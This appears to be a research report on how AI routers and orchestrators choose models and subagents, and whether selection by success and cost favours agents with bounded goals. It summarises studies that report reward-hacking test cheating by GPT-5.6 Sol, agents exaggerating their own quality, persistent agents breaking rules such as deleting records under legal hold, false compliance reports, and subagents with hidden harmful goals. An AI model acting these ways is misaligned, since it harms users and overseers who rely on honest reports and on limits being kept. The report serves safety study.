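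Abnormal did use random assignment to test individual models. It sent OpenAI's Astra 10 percent of eligible requests, found no benefit on simple work, and then gave it up to 40 percent of the requests that would have gone to Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model. Astra looked much faster on whole requests, but it was also getting smaller jobs, so Abnormal compared the models per turn (one step of the agent's work). Astra cost about twice as much per turn and took 14 percent less time. Abnormal saw no gain in capability that would justify the price and ended the trial.

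Comparing costs per turn corrects for job size but hides differences in how many turns each model needs. If each turn cost the same, an agent that finished in five turns would look no cheaper than one that took twenty. Random assignment should have given Astra and Sol similar jobs, apart from chance differences. If Abnormal judged a job's size by the number of turns, some of Astra's "smaller" jobs may have been ordinary ones that it finished sooner. At twice the price per turn, Astra would be cheaper overall if it needed fewer than half as many turns.

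To update the policy, a scheduled program compares the judge's choices and reasons with each run's cost and duration, looking for routine work that went to an unnecessarily strong model and hard work that went to one that was too weak. It proposes changes to the prompt, which Abnormal's staff review and test on past requests before using them. Cost and duration are much easier to record than whether a model was capable enough for a hard job, so the review could start to favor cheaper models unless the staff watch for it.

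### Who can change the criteria

The table below shows who controls each part of the choice.

| Product | Who fixes the pool | Who sets the balance | Success signal | Can a person see the choice? | How a person can override it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's automatic switching, as of June 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI | In 2025: model switches, preferences and measured correctness | Not always | Turn switching off or pick a mode |
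| Microsoft's model router | Microsoft, or the customer through a subset | Customer picks one of three modes | Predictions from Microsoft's training data | Yes, in each response | Change the subset or call a model directly |
| AWS's prompt router | Customer picks two models from a family, or uses AWS's default pair | Customer sets a quality margin | Quality predicted by AWS | Yes, in each response | Change the margin or call a model directly |
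| Switchyard | Developer | Developer | Can include tool results and errors | Yes, if the developer records it | Change the rules |
| Fugu | Sakana | Sakana | Correct answers, in the published designs | No | Use another service |
| LiteLLM's adaptive router | Operator | Operator sets two weights | Phrases in users' messages | Yes, in each response | Demand a minimum tier |
| Nora | Abnormal's staff | Abnormal's staff, in a prompt | Cost and duration, with human review | Yes, with a reason | Name a model in the request |

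People set the criteria in every case, which supports the view that automated selection is still indirect human choice. But the people who set them are often not the ones who see how an agent behaves. ChatGPT users, for example, saw the answers while OpenAI controlled the router. At Abnormal, by contrast, an engineer who gets a careless repair can complain to the colleagues who maintain the prompt, and they can change it that week.

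Overriding a router's choice of model usually affects only later requests. If a subagent has already sent an email or changed a database, learning which model did it doesn't undo the action. The most useful controls for agents therefore apply before the work starts, such as restricting the pool of models or letting the application refuse the router's recommendation.

None of these companies lists limits on a candidate's goals among its criteria. Customers of Microsoft and AWS couldn't add such a criterion to the router's calculation, but they could exclude models they had found to be overactive. Abnormal could add a sentence to its prompt asking for models that stop when the tests pass, but the judge could apply it only if the models' profiles included that information.

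In August 2026, OpenAI began ranking ChatGPT's plugins, which connect it to other services, partly by whether people keep using them after installation. This criterion could work against tools that people stop needing once a task is done. A plugin that perfectly moves someone's files to a new service once would probably rank below one that people open every day. OpenAI uses this ranking to recommend plugins to people, so it isn't a router, but a router could easily use the same signal.

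### How much model use passes through automated choice

There seems to be no good public figure for the share of model use in which software picks the model. Microsoft shows customers how their own requests divide among models, but publishes no total for its router. OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, and Cursor, a code editor, can pick a model automatically but also let users pick one, so counting all their traffic would overstate the share.

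The answer would also depend on whether we count requests or tokens. Suppose an application makes 100 requests, and a router handles 80 short ones while a programmer has assigned a fixed model to the other 20. If each of the 20 uses ten times as many tokens as a short one, the router handles 80 percent of the requests but only about 29 percent of the tokens (80 / 280).

In ChatGPT, the share has almost certainly fallen since August 2025, because OpenAI removed automatic switching, first for most free users and later for Plus and Pro subscribers. The share may well be rising among companies that build agents. Shivam reports that Google Cloud has added routing to its API Gateway, and that several makers of similar software are connecting their products to Switchyard. This makes routing more widely available, but companies may not use it much.

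Orchestrators' choices are even harder to count, because when an orchestrator picks a subagent inside a customer's own harness, the company that runs the subagent's model may receive only an ordinary request, with no sign that another model chose it.

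## Whether safety, permissions or a subagent's goals count in the choice

Some selectors follow rules that override quality, cost and speed. A company may bar its router from sending customer records to outside models, and an AI provider may send questions about toxins to a weaker model. Such rules can shift a lot of work from one candidate to another. Nearly all documented rules depend on the request, the user or the access a candidate receives, not on the candidate's goal.

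### Rules about where data may go

Rules about data usually determine which models are eligible before any scoring. For example, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a help page from 2026, lists Opus 5 as compatible with "zero data retention", which means the provider doesn't store a customer's prompts and answers. A hospital whose contracts require this would have to exclude every model that doesn't support it, however cheap or accurate.

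Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind propose a more graded rule in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework for people and AI agents that hand tasks to one another. The delegator looks for the highest chance of success within strict limits on leaks of private information. A task that needs little background information can go to an agent the delegator hardly trusts, while one that exposes a customer's history needs a trusted agent.

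A strict limit rules out any candidate that breaks it, however cheap it is. Most routing formulas use weighted penalties instead. If leaking data only lowers a candidate's score, the candidate can still be chosen if it is cheap enough. ToolOrchestra's preference for private tools was a weight, so an attempt that sent a question to an outside model could still earn the top reward.

These rules concern the data in the request and who handles it. An agent that runs on an approved machine satisfies them whether its goal is open-ended or bounded.

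### Sending risky requests to another model

OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025) that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog that when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, ChatGPT could switch mid-chat to a reasoning model or to a GPT-5 model designed to handle them with extra care. He said that ChatGPT decided separately for each message and that the switch was temporary.

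OpenAI later wrote, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, that it had moved such conversations to "safer models". This is the clearest product example of safety counting in the choice of model. But "safer" here refers to how a model answers someone in distress, and a model that does this very well could still have open-ended goals when it works as an agent. OpenAI also reports 65 to 80 percent fewer responses that fell short of its standards, but it links this to model improvements made with mental health experts, so the figure isn't evidence about routing. On ChatGPT's main paid plans, switching models for safety has outlasted ordinary automatic switching.

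Anthropic's fallback rules can choose a less capable model for safety reasons. Its *classifiers*, small AI systems that sort content, check every request to Claude Fable 5. If one detects a biology task that Anthropic restricts, such as virology work that could serve either medicine or weapons, Opus 5 answers instead. Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that Opus 5 is less capable in biology and so would be less help to a malicious user. An ordinary router would choose Fable 5 for the same greater skill that rules it out here. Capability still matters among the remaining models, since Anthropic says the substitute may be its next most capable model.

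A rule like this can shift a lot of work from one model to another, even when neither model changes. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In August 2026 it narrowed the classifier, and biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent in its own tests. If the old classifier sent 1,000 biology requests to Opus 5, the new one would send about 150 and leave the other 850 with Fable 5.

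The checks also affect agents. On Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic's classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. Automatic switching works the same way in Claude Code. If an agent were fixing an export bug in a toxicology database, opening a record could trigger a switch from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5 partway through. Opus 5 would then handle the rest of the conversation unless the user switched back. If users turn automatic switching off, the conversation pauses instead. Developers who use Anthropic's API get no fallback unless they set one up.

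Providers also consider who is asking. Anthropic says it is adding trust signals about users' accounts to its safeguards, and it relaxes some restrictions for organizations whose security or life-science work it has verified. For some GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI bases extra safety checks on the request and recent account activity, and the user can retry with a faster model that may be less capable. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a fallback to GPT-5.2 for requests that its detection systems flag as risky cybersecurity work. All these rules concern what a person might do with the answer, and none depends on whether the model would stop once it had finished the task.

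### Permissions for a chosen subagent

Permissions mostly matter after the choice, because they determine what the chosen subagent can do. They affect the choice when a job needs a tool that some candidates lack. For example, the sample reviewer in Claude Code's manual couldn't do a job that requires editing files. Storyteq, a marketing software company, controls each agent's tools through a separate key, and its documentation warns developers not to expect fields for tools or permissions in an agent's published description. An orchestrator that reads only the description therefore can't compare candidates by the tools they can access.

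Delegation can widen access by accident. An orchestrator that isn't allowed to send email might call a subagent that is. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) proposes rules under which tools, budget and memory narrow as work passes to a subagent. For a set of tools *T* and a budget *B*, narrowing means

T(subagent) ⊆ T(orchestrator) and B(subagent) ≤ B(orchestrator)

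Suppose the orchestrator in the export task can read and edit the project and has 40,000 tokens left. It could give a reviewer read-only access and 10,000 tokens. It could not let the reviewer email customers, because it does not have that permission itself.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest a similar rule and add a time limit. In high-stakes work, an agent would receive access only for the duration of the task, sometimes after a person approved the access. A sudden drop in the agent's reputation would cancel its permissions along the whole chain of delegation. They also propose restricting particular operations, for example by letting an agent read only certain rows of a table.

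In *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, Prakash (2026) attaches a contract to each delegated task. His sample contract requires a summary of a quarterly report in at most 300 words, including the revenue figures. It sets a deadline, forbids speculative projections, and limits the work to 6,000 tokens and five cents. If the subagent uses 8,200 tokens, the orchestrator's software can reject the result but keep the text for inspection.

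Such a contract limits the assignment in amount, scope and time, but it doesn't show whether the subagent will consider the work finished when the summary is done. It is also a weak external limit, because the software checks the budget only after the subagent has spent the tokens, and the subagent may misreport how many it used. Prakash describes the contract as a way to express policy, not to enforce it.

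*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) sets a much stricter standard. A system passes only if a subagent can't exceed the authority it received even when an attacker controls all of its output. Of four widely used agent frameworks, three had no built-in way to confine a subagent, and the fourth had only a partial one. The paper points readers to a commercial product, VotalAI's LLM Shield, so an independent check of the frameworks would be useful.

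The standard treats every subagent as untrustworthy, so nobody has to find out its goals. That is sensible for security, but it gives a selector no reason to prefer a subagent with bounded goals. It also allows subagents to do far more work than a task needs. For example, a subagent with permission to edit the paging module can rewrite the whole module without exceeding its authority.

### Scores for trust and reputation

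Tomašev and colleagues come closer to judging the candidate itself. They define reputation as an agent's public, verifiable record and trust as the delegator's private judgement, with a threshold the delegator sets for each kind of task. An agent with an excellent reputation might still fall below the threshold for moving money. The delegator first filters candidates by reputation, then uses trust to decide how much freedom the chosen agent gets. An agent with little trust might work under constant oversight and a cap on the value of its transactions.

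One version of the record would show, for each completed task, whether the agent succeeded, what resources it used, whether it met the deadline, how good the result was and whether it obeyed the constraints. The entries on constraints could serve as a history of scope violations. If a subagent edited configuration files that nobody had mentioned, the delegator could record this so that later orchestrators could avoid that subagent, but somebody would have to notice the edits first. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish checking the final result from monitoring the work itself, and note that monitoring takes more resources. They also warn that an agent could build a good record by accepting only easy jobs.

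Their proposed framework includes a safety score based on how well an agent follows safety procedures. They expect some agents to skip expensive safety checks to win work on price or speed, and they want checks to be mandatory for certain tasks, such as financial transactions, regardless of an agent's price. They haven't tested whether orchestrators that used the framework would choose differently.

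*Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) shows how several trust values could become one score that governs what an agent is allowed to do. It uses a generalized mean, which in its simplest form, for *n* values, is

Φₚ = ((t₁ᵖ + t₂ᵖ + … + tₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The lower *p* is, the more the worst value counts. Suppose an agent has values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. With *p* at 1, the score is the ordinary average, 0.7. With *p* at −1 it is 0.54, and as *p* falls without limit the score approaches 0.3. An operator who required a score of 0.6 would accept the agent with *p* at 1 and refuse it with *p* at −1. Before it calculates the mean, the method also carries a low value in one layer of trust into other layers that depend on it.

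A designer could include restraint as one of the values, and with a low *p*, excellent code would then not make up for an agent's overreach. Somebody would still have to measure restraint, because the formula can't.

A single score can also hide differences between tasks. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) considers a separate score, R(i | k), for agent *i* on tasks that need skill *k*. If an agent deserved 0.9 for coding and 0.5 for translation, an overall score of 0.7 would be wrong for both. According to the paper, separate scores are not automatically better. One likely problem is too little evidence, since 40 completed jobs spread evenly over ten skills leave only four for each score.

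### When agents report their own quality

A selector may have to rely on scores that candidates give themselves. Prakash tested the risk of exaggerated scores with ten simulated agents whose true quality ranged from 0.45 to 0.95. Seven reported their quality honestly, and three exaggerated it by 0.35 to 0.45, which put them at the top of the list. A router that relied on these reports sent all 100 tasks to the exaggerators, and the average quality of the work was 0.55, compared with 0.68 for random choice. A router that was given the true values achieved 0.95, as expected, because it could always pick the best agent.

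In Prakash's simulation, choosing agents by their self-reported scores was worse than choosing at random in ten of 36 versions, mostly those where many agents exaggerated heavily. In the other versions, the scores were still accurate enough to be useful.

He also tried ten reasoning tasks with real models. The candidates were Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku, and a copy of Haiku that could answer only in one or two sentences but claimed the highest quality. Sonnet also judged the answers. A router that believed the claims always chose the restricted copy, and its answers scored 8.90 out of 10. Random choice scored 9.30, and so did always choosing Sonnet, which had the best verified score. In this small test, choosing by verified score did no better than choosing at random.

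Developers would have an incentive to exaggerate claims about goals too. If orchestrators began to favour subagents described as stopping when the job is done, every developer would have a reason to describe theirs that way. These claims would also be harder to check than claims about quality, because a test would have to continue after the subagent had succeeded.

### What an agent's description contains

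The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, lets agents from different companies find one another and exchange work. Each agent publishes an *Agent Card*, a file that other software can read before handing over a task. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* calls the card a "self-describing manifest", so the information in it is self-reported. The table divides the card's fields into required and optional, as specification.website's *A2A agent cards* does.

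| Field | Required? | What it tells an orchestrator | Room for a goal or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, description and version | Yes | What the agent is | Only as free text in the description |
| Supported interfaces | Yes | Where and how to contact it | None |
| Capabilities | Yes | Technical features, such as sending results as they arrive | Only through an optional extension |
| Default input and output modes | Yes | Formats it accepts and returns | None |
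| Skills | Yes | An identifier, name, description and tags for each skill | Only as free text |
| Provider, documentation link and icon | No | Who offers it and where to read more | Only in the linked documentation |
| Security schemes | No | How a caller identifies itself | None |
| Signatures | No | Evidence of who signed the card | None |

None of these fields is reserved for an agent's goal, the limits on that goal or a history of scope violations. Google Cloud's slightly different list of card fields has no such field either.

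The "security schemes" fields in an agent's card describe how a caller logs in, for example with an API key, and don't show that the agent is safe. A signature can help show that the card comes from a certain company and that nobody has altered it, but a company can sign a false description.

The A2A format has no standard field for limits on an agent's goals, but a developer could write "stops when the listed tests pass" in a skill's description, and an orchestrator that reads the text could take it into account when choosing a subagent. Companies could also agree on an extension that adds a standard field for such limits.

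The protocol's purpose helps explain the omission. According to the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the protocol is for "potentially opaque" agents, which cooperate without access to one another's internal workings. Developers often state an agent's goal in its system prompt, which a company may not want a competitor to read.

Descriptions of models within a single system are often just as limited. JARVIS, LiteLLM and DecisionBench have no entry for a model's goals, though DecisionBench's step counts and scores for following a business's rules come closer to describing them.

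As Feng and colleagues describe it, Safe-MoMA's orchestrator uses four kinds of information: the task, the history of the run so far, the money and time already spent, and an estimate of how well each candidate performs by subject and difficulty. It does not use a safety rating. The history includes tool calls, so the orchestrator might detect that a subagent had gone beyond its task, but only after giving it work in that run.

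### What orchestrators did when a subagent had a harmful goal

In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested orchestrators that weren't told one of their subagents had a harmful goal. Their TrustFork benchmark (September 2026) has 1,890 tasks. They ran these on 16 combinations of orchestrator and harness and got 27,826 valid runs.

Each task gave the orchestrator four subagents. Three served the user, and the fourth had a private goal of ignoring risks, causing the harm in the scenario, or gaining authority over the work. The orchestrator couldn't change files itself, so every change went through a subagent it had authorized.

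When another subagent contradicted the risky one, the orchestrator still acted on the risky subagent's advice 72.0 percent of the time on average, either by adopting its recommendation or by letting it carry out the work. The rate ranged from 48.0 percent for MiniMax-M3 in the OpenClaw harness to 100 percent for Kimi-K2.6 in OpenCode, and it exceeded 50 percent in 14 of the 16 systems.

By Mao and colleagues' count, authority persisted after a contradiction in 760 runs, or under 3 percent of the total, so the 72.0 percent doesn't mean that harmful subagents took over most runs. Often no contradiction arrived. When orchestrators could consult as few subagents as they liked, 73.2 percent of tasks produced no evidence against any response. The average also gives each system equal weight, however few contradictions it received, and a system's percentage may be unreliable when it rests on only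 a few. A language model judged the runs, and its agreement with human experts on this measure was good but imperfect, at 0.72 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

Acting on the risky advice did not always cause damage. In OpenCode, the two Kimi orchestrators followed the risky subagent most often after a contradiction, yet their final files had the lowest harm scores of the eight orchestrators. A developer who checked only those files would have rated them the safest.

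In tasks where some response was unsafe, consulting all four subagents instead of letting the orchestrator decide which to consult reduced the adoption of unsafe advice from 63.8 to 33.5 percent. However, the share of tasks in which the risk spread to later work fell by only five percentage points. When one response recommended a dangerous action, a safer response was available in 84.0 percent of tasks but determined the outcome in 25.0 percent.

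Among tasks where all four subagents answered and contradicting evidence arrived, the risk spread in 13.4 percent when the orchestrator corrected its decision before the first action, compared with 56.5 percent when it did so afterwards. This further supports applying controls before a subagent starts work.

TrustFork shows that orchestrators often kept relying on a subagent with a bad goal after another subagent had given them a reason for doubt. It does not show that they would ignore a reliable statement of the goal, because they never received one. The private goals were also harmful, but harmful goals are not always open-ended. An agent that wants ever more authority may have no stopping point, while an agent that ignores the risks of one small job can have a bounded goal.

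### Displayed identity and trust

DecisionBench couldn't separate a preference for a developer's own models from good judgement about their skill. TrustFork offers more direct evidence because the identity shown to an orchestrator could differ from that of the model doing the work. Orchestrators obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9 percent of tasks when model families were labelled accurately and in 74.6 percent when the labels were reversed. The effect on final decisions was smaller, as the risky response determined what the system did in 18.1 percent of tasks with accurate labels and 25.3 percent with reversed ones.

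These figures suggest that orchestrators trust some subagents because of the family they appear to belong to. But in the examples Mao and colleagues publish, the group of subagents changed along with the label, so the label may not explain the whole difference. In groups that mixed several families, subagents that really belonged to the orchestrator's family also received about 20 percentage points more of the tasks than an even split would give them. Some of that preference could reflect the subagents' skill.

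With MiniMax-M3 as the orchestrator, Mao and colleagues also tried hiding the identities. This improved 20 of 24 measurements across three harnesses, although harm in the final files rose slightly in two of the harnesses. Requiring an independent check before any change to the files worked well in two harnesses, though in one of them, OpenCode, it raised the time per task from 153 to 341 seconds. The check made most measures worse in OpenClaw, which passed on fewer of the subagents' answers.

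Proving that the subagents' identities were genuine raised the harm score in all three harnesses, from 17.6 to 24.1 in OpenCode. Mao and colleagues think the proof made the label more persuasive. The proof showed which model was behind a subagent, but not whether its goal was harmful, because the goal was in the subagent's private instructions and the same model could have been given a harmless one.

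## How selection for success and cost could favour or disfavour bounded goals

Selectors seldom receive any information about a candidate's goal, so bounded goals will mostly become more or less common through indirect selection. George Price, a chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary biology, derived an equation that shows when this happens. In the form that Gardner (2020) gives in *Price's equation made clear*, it is

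change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here *z* is how much of a trait each candidate has. A candidate's "fitness", *w*, is its next share of the work divided by its present share, so one that goes from 10 to 12 percent has a fitness of 1.2. The first term, the covariance of *w* and *z*, is positive when candidates with more of the trait tend to gain work. The second term covers changes in the candidates themselves, such as a new version that loses a habit. If the candidates don't change, only the covariance remains. *The Price Equation Program* notes that biologists have used this short form widely to study natural selection:

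change in average z = Cov(w, z)

Selection can favour a trait that the selector never measures. A selector that chose models by price alone would still make a habit of stopping early more common if the cheap models happened to have it.

The Price equation doesn't require living things either. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it for any two sets whose members correspond, and this month's and next month's shares of traffic fit his definitions. The equation is a mathematical identity, so it doesn't predict outcomes by itself. Critics have compared it to a footballer's advice that the way to win is to score more goals than the other team. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs that advice. Applied to routing, the equation shows that the thing to measure is whether the candidates that gain work tend to have bounded goals.

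### An invented example

Suppose a pool contains two types of coding agent, each with half the traffic. The numbers here are invented. Open-ended agents, which keep looking for improvements, succeed 80 percent of the time and cost 0.4 per task on a scale from 0 to 1. Bounded agents, which stop when the job is done, succeed 75 percent of the time and cost 0.2. The selector divides the next round of traffic in proportion to each type's score.

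| What the selector scores | Open-ended agents' score | Bounded agents' score | Bounded agents' next share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0.80 | 0.75 | 48.4% |
| Success and cost, weighted equally | 0.20 | 0.275 | 57.9% |
| Success only, with scope violations as failures | 0.70 | 0.75 | 51.7% |

If *z* is 1 for a bounded agent and 0 for an open-ended one, the average of *z* is the bounded agents' share. When only success counts, the average score is 0.775, so the bounded agents' fitness *w* is 0.75 / 0.775, or about 0.968. The covariance of *w* and *z* is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which is 0.5 × 0.968 − 1 × 0.5, or about −0.016. The bounded share therefore falls from 50 to 48.4 percent.

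The second row uses the usual routing formula, (1 − λ)*p* − λ*c*, with λ set to 0.5. The bounded agents gain traffic at any λ above 0.2, the point at which their lower cost exactly offsets their lower success rate. In the third row, one in eight of the open-ended agents' successes involved a scope violation, such as an edit to a file nobody had mentioned, and the selector counts these as failures.

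Sharing traffic in proportion to scores is a weak form of selection. If the selector instead sent all traffic to the highest scorer, as many routers nearly do, the bounded agents would get none in the first row and all of it in the other two.

Small effects also add up over repeated rounds. After ten rounds, the bounded share would fall to 34 percent if selection used success alone and rise to 96 percent if it also included cost. This calculation assumes that the scores never change, and Frank points out that the Price equation by itself doesn't contain enough information to follow a population through many rounds.

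The second term of the equation can reverse the result. If the selector counts cost but retraining removes the habit of stopping from a fifth of the bounded agents, their share would be 46.3 percent instead of 57.9. The starting mix also matters, because selection can only act on existing variation. If only 5 percent of the traffic had gone to bounded agents at first, the same advantage would have raised their share to 6.7 percent. If every candidate had an open-ended goal, no scoring rule could favour bounded ones.

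### What counts as success

The third row of the table requires a scorer that detects scope violations. One example is *Safe Success*, a measure in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), which counts a run only if the agent takes the right action on the right target and does nothing more. Most coding benchmarks, according to *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), instead credit any run that finishes the task, whatever else the agent did.

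The choice of scoring rule can make a large difference. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, found this in June when it tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

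METR uses "cheating" to mean exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In its intermediate submissions for one task, the model hid code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
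| Failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement, but they illustrate a risk for routers whose labels come from automatic tests. If the tests don't detect the exploits, the router greatly overestimates a model's ability and sends it more work partly because it cheats.

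A selector that penalized cheating would favour bounded goals only if the agents that cheat also tended to have unbounded ones. Cheating isn't itself evidence of an unbounded goal. An agent that finds the answer key, copies the answer and stops has fully achieved the goal of passing the test, and an agent that endlessly improves its code may never cheat. METR thinks that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats, so the rate doesn't measure a fixed trait of the model.

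### A market of arithmetic agents

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, observed indirect selection in an experiment. They ran populations of 20 agents that were all based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had the same tool for submitting answers, and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent tried the same problem: multiplying two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting one product from the other.

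Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer brought a fine of 500. In the token market, wrong answers brought no fine, but each output token cost one unit. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the population. To replace it, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a variation of that survivor's system prompt for the new agent.

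A third, neutral condition had no payments. In each round, two randomly chosen agents left, and their replacements came from randomly chosen parents. This control matters because a language model that rewrites prompts may shift them in some direction even without selection. The researchers ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Average tokens, first to last round |
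|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The token market never rewarded wrong answers, but accuracy collapsed there because agents that wrote out their working were more often right and also used more tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use correlated at 0.82. Some evolved prompts in the accuracy market included instructions to double-check calculations, while some in the token market included instructions not to write a single word.

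The agents couldn't have planned any of this, because they had no memory, received no feedback and had no information about the payment rule. The model that rewrote their prompts had no information about the rule either. In eight of the ten runs of the token market, the whole final population descended from a single founding agent. This never happened in the neutral condition.

The neutral populations also drifted toward longer and more accurate answers, though the drift was not statistically significant. Final token use in the accuracy market was not significantly higher than in the neutral condition, so rewriting alone, without selection, might account for the rise there. The other three changes differed significantly from the neutral results.

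Every agent in this market receives every problem and earns payment under a fixed rule, so no buyer compares candidates and chooses one to do the work, as a router would. The removal and copying of agents is more like a team deleting its expensive subagents and copying its cheap ones. Success also has no effect in the token market, while most of the routers described earlier combine success with cost.

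The researchers didn't test a market that charged for both errors and tokens, but their figures allow a rough estimate. If both rules had applied, the average final agent from the accuracy market would have lost 373 units per round, and the average one from the token market 510. The accurate agents would have done better at any price below about 1.5 units per token. But both types would soon have gone bankrupt, and a real mixed market might have produced prompts that were both accurate and brief.

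Pilgrim and colleagues used one model and one kind of task, and adjusted some settings in a pilot. They present the experiment as one set of conditions in which agents evolve, not as a forecast. The experiment also doesn't test bounded goals, because every agent had the same small job with a definite end.

### What a cost penalty rewards

Cost penalties are the main reason to expect selection to favour bounded goals, because an agent that looks for more work after finishing a job uses extra tokens and time. For example, without its cost reward, the orchestrator E3-Orch had its subagents do much more work for little gain.

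Persistence can make a run much more expensive. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open models office tasks in simulated organizations. In one of two conditions, the harness told the model not to stop until the task was fully done, and sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped too soon. This raised the median input per run from 255,000 to 934,000 tokens, and median tool calls from 22 to 41. In a router that penalized token use, this increase would count heavily against the persistent version.

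But a cost penalty favours any agent that spends little, whatever its reason. Suppose four agents each send a small bill for work on the export bug. The first stops because the tests pass, the second reaches its turn limit, and the third claims success without running the tests. The fourth wants to repair as many projects as it can, so it spends no more than it needs to on this one. A selector that sees only the bills can't distinguish these agents, and only the first has clearly behaved as one would expect of an agent with a bounded goal. If the selector also checks success, it can reject the third agent's work, and perhaps the second's, but not the fourth's.

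The token market shows a simpler version of the same problem. Its agents stopped early, but mostly before they had the right answer. A bounded goal gives an agent a reason to stop once the job is complete, but no reason to stop just because the job has become expensive. A careful agent with a bounded goal may cost more than a careless one with an open-ended goal, because it runs every test needed to confirm that it has finished.

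Low token prices can also hide a persistent agent's extra token use. If one model's tokens cost a fifth as much as another's, it can use 3.7 times as many, about the increase in input that persistence caused, and still cost a quarter less. A developer could therefore keep a persistent agent competitive by running it on a cheaper model. Latency penalties have a similar weakness, since faster hardware can make up for extra steps.

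Selection for low cost therefore favours bounded goals only to the extent that agents with such goals cost less. In the invented example they cost half as much, but no study described here has measured that difference for real agents matched in skill and price.

### Persistence, success and broken rules

Selection for success would be more worrying if the habits that help agents finish jobs also led them to exceed their authority. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a persistence prompt like the one in *Unfinished-Bench*. On a set of hard optimization problems, the prompt raised the share of runs with a valid solution from 60.0 to 78.9 percent in three models. It also made them call tools 2.5 times as often.

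The researchers then gave four models three tasks that no agent could complete without breaking a documented rule. In one, an agent had to shrink a store of records below a size limit, which it could do only by deleting records under a legal hold. The prompt raised the rate of violations from 29.2 to 58.3 percent. The rate for GPT-5.6 Luna, the only commercial model in the test, rose from zero to 27.1 percent.

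A selector that rewarded success would therefore tend to favour the persistent version and indirectly select for more violations, although the gains and the violations come from different tasks. A penalty on tool calls would favour the less persistent version, but perhaps not reliably. Some agents dealt with the full record store by changing one setting to raise its permitted size. When the forbidden route is also the short one, such a penalty could favour violations.

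For the three open models, violations fell from 68.8 percent with no user to 41.7 percent when a simulated user asked for reasons before letting the agent continue. They fell only to 65.3 percent when the user just expressed trust. An orchestrator that hands over a subtask and waits for the result seems closer to the trusting user.

*Unfinished-Bench* found the same pattern on a larger scale, with 97 scenarios in which the agent could fully meet its goal only by breaking a rule. The persistence prompt raised violations from 32.2 to 43.6 percent when the rule was in an internal document, and from 4.7 to 8.5 percent when the user stated it. Nearly all the agents that broke a documented rule under this prompt had already retrieved the rule. Models differed greatly, with GLM 5.3 breaking 1.0 percent of documented rules under the persistence prompt and gpt-oss-120b breaking 89.7 percent. A selector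 that checked only whether the goal was met could not reward GLM 5.3 for following the rules.

The agents' reports wouldn't always reveal violations. In 12 of 20 sampled violations that occurred only with persistence, Gemma 4 26B falsely reported that it had complied.

A persistent agent can have a bounded goal rather than an open-ended one. "Don't stop until it's fully done" describes a goal with an end, and an agent could break a rule to reach that end. These experiments support a link between persistence and overreach, but they don't show that agents with bounded goals overreach less.

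The link between skill and overreach is less clear across different models. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 30 computer-security tasks, each with a hidden code to find. The models first tried the tasks with no limits on scope, to measure their capability, and then with limits that put the code out of bounds. A language model looked for other violations in the records of runs that hadn't produced the code.

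| Model | Tasks solved with no limits | Runs that stayed within scope |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1% | 34.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 67.8% | 42.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 55.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.4% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 44.4% | 60.6% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 12.2% | 86.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 12.2% | 75.6% |

The Price equation applies directly to this table. If the eight models began with equal traffic and a selector then divided it in proportion to capability, the average rate of staying within scope would fall from 61.3 to 55.9 percent. Nearly all of that drop comes from the two weakest models, which may look well behaved partly because they rarely got far enough to cross a boundary. Without them, the average would fall from 54.6 to 54.2 percent. A selector that sent everything to the most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, would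 raise the average to 70 percent, because that model also stayed within scope more often than most of the others.

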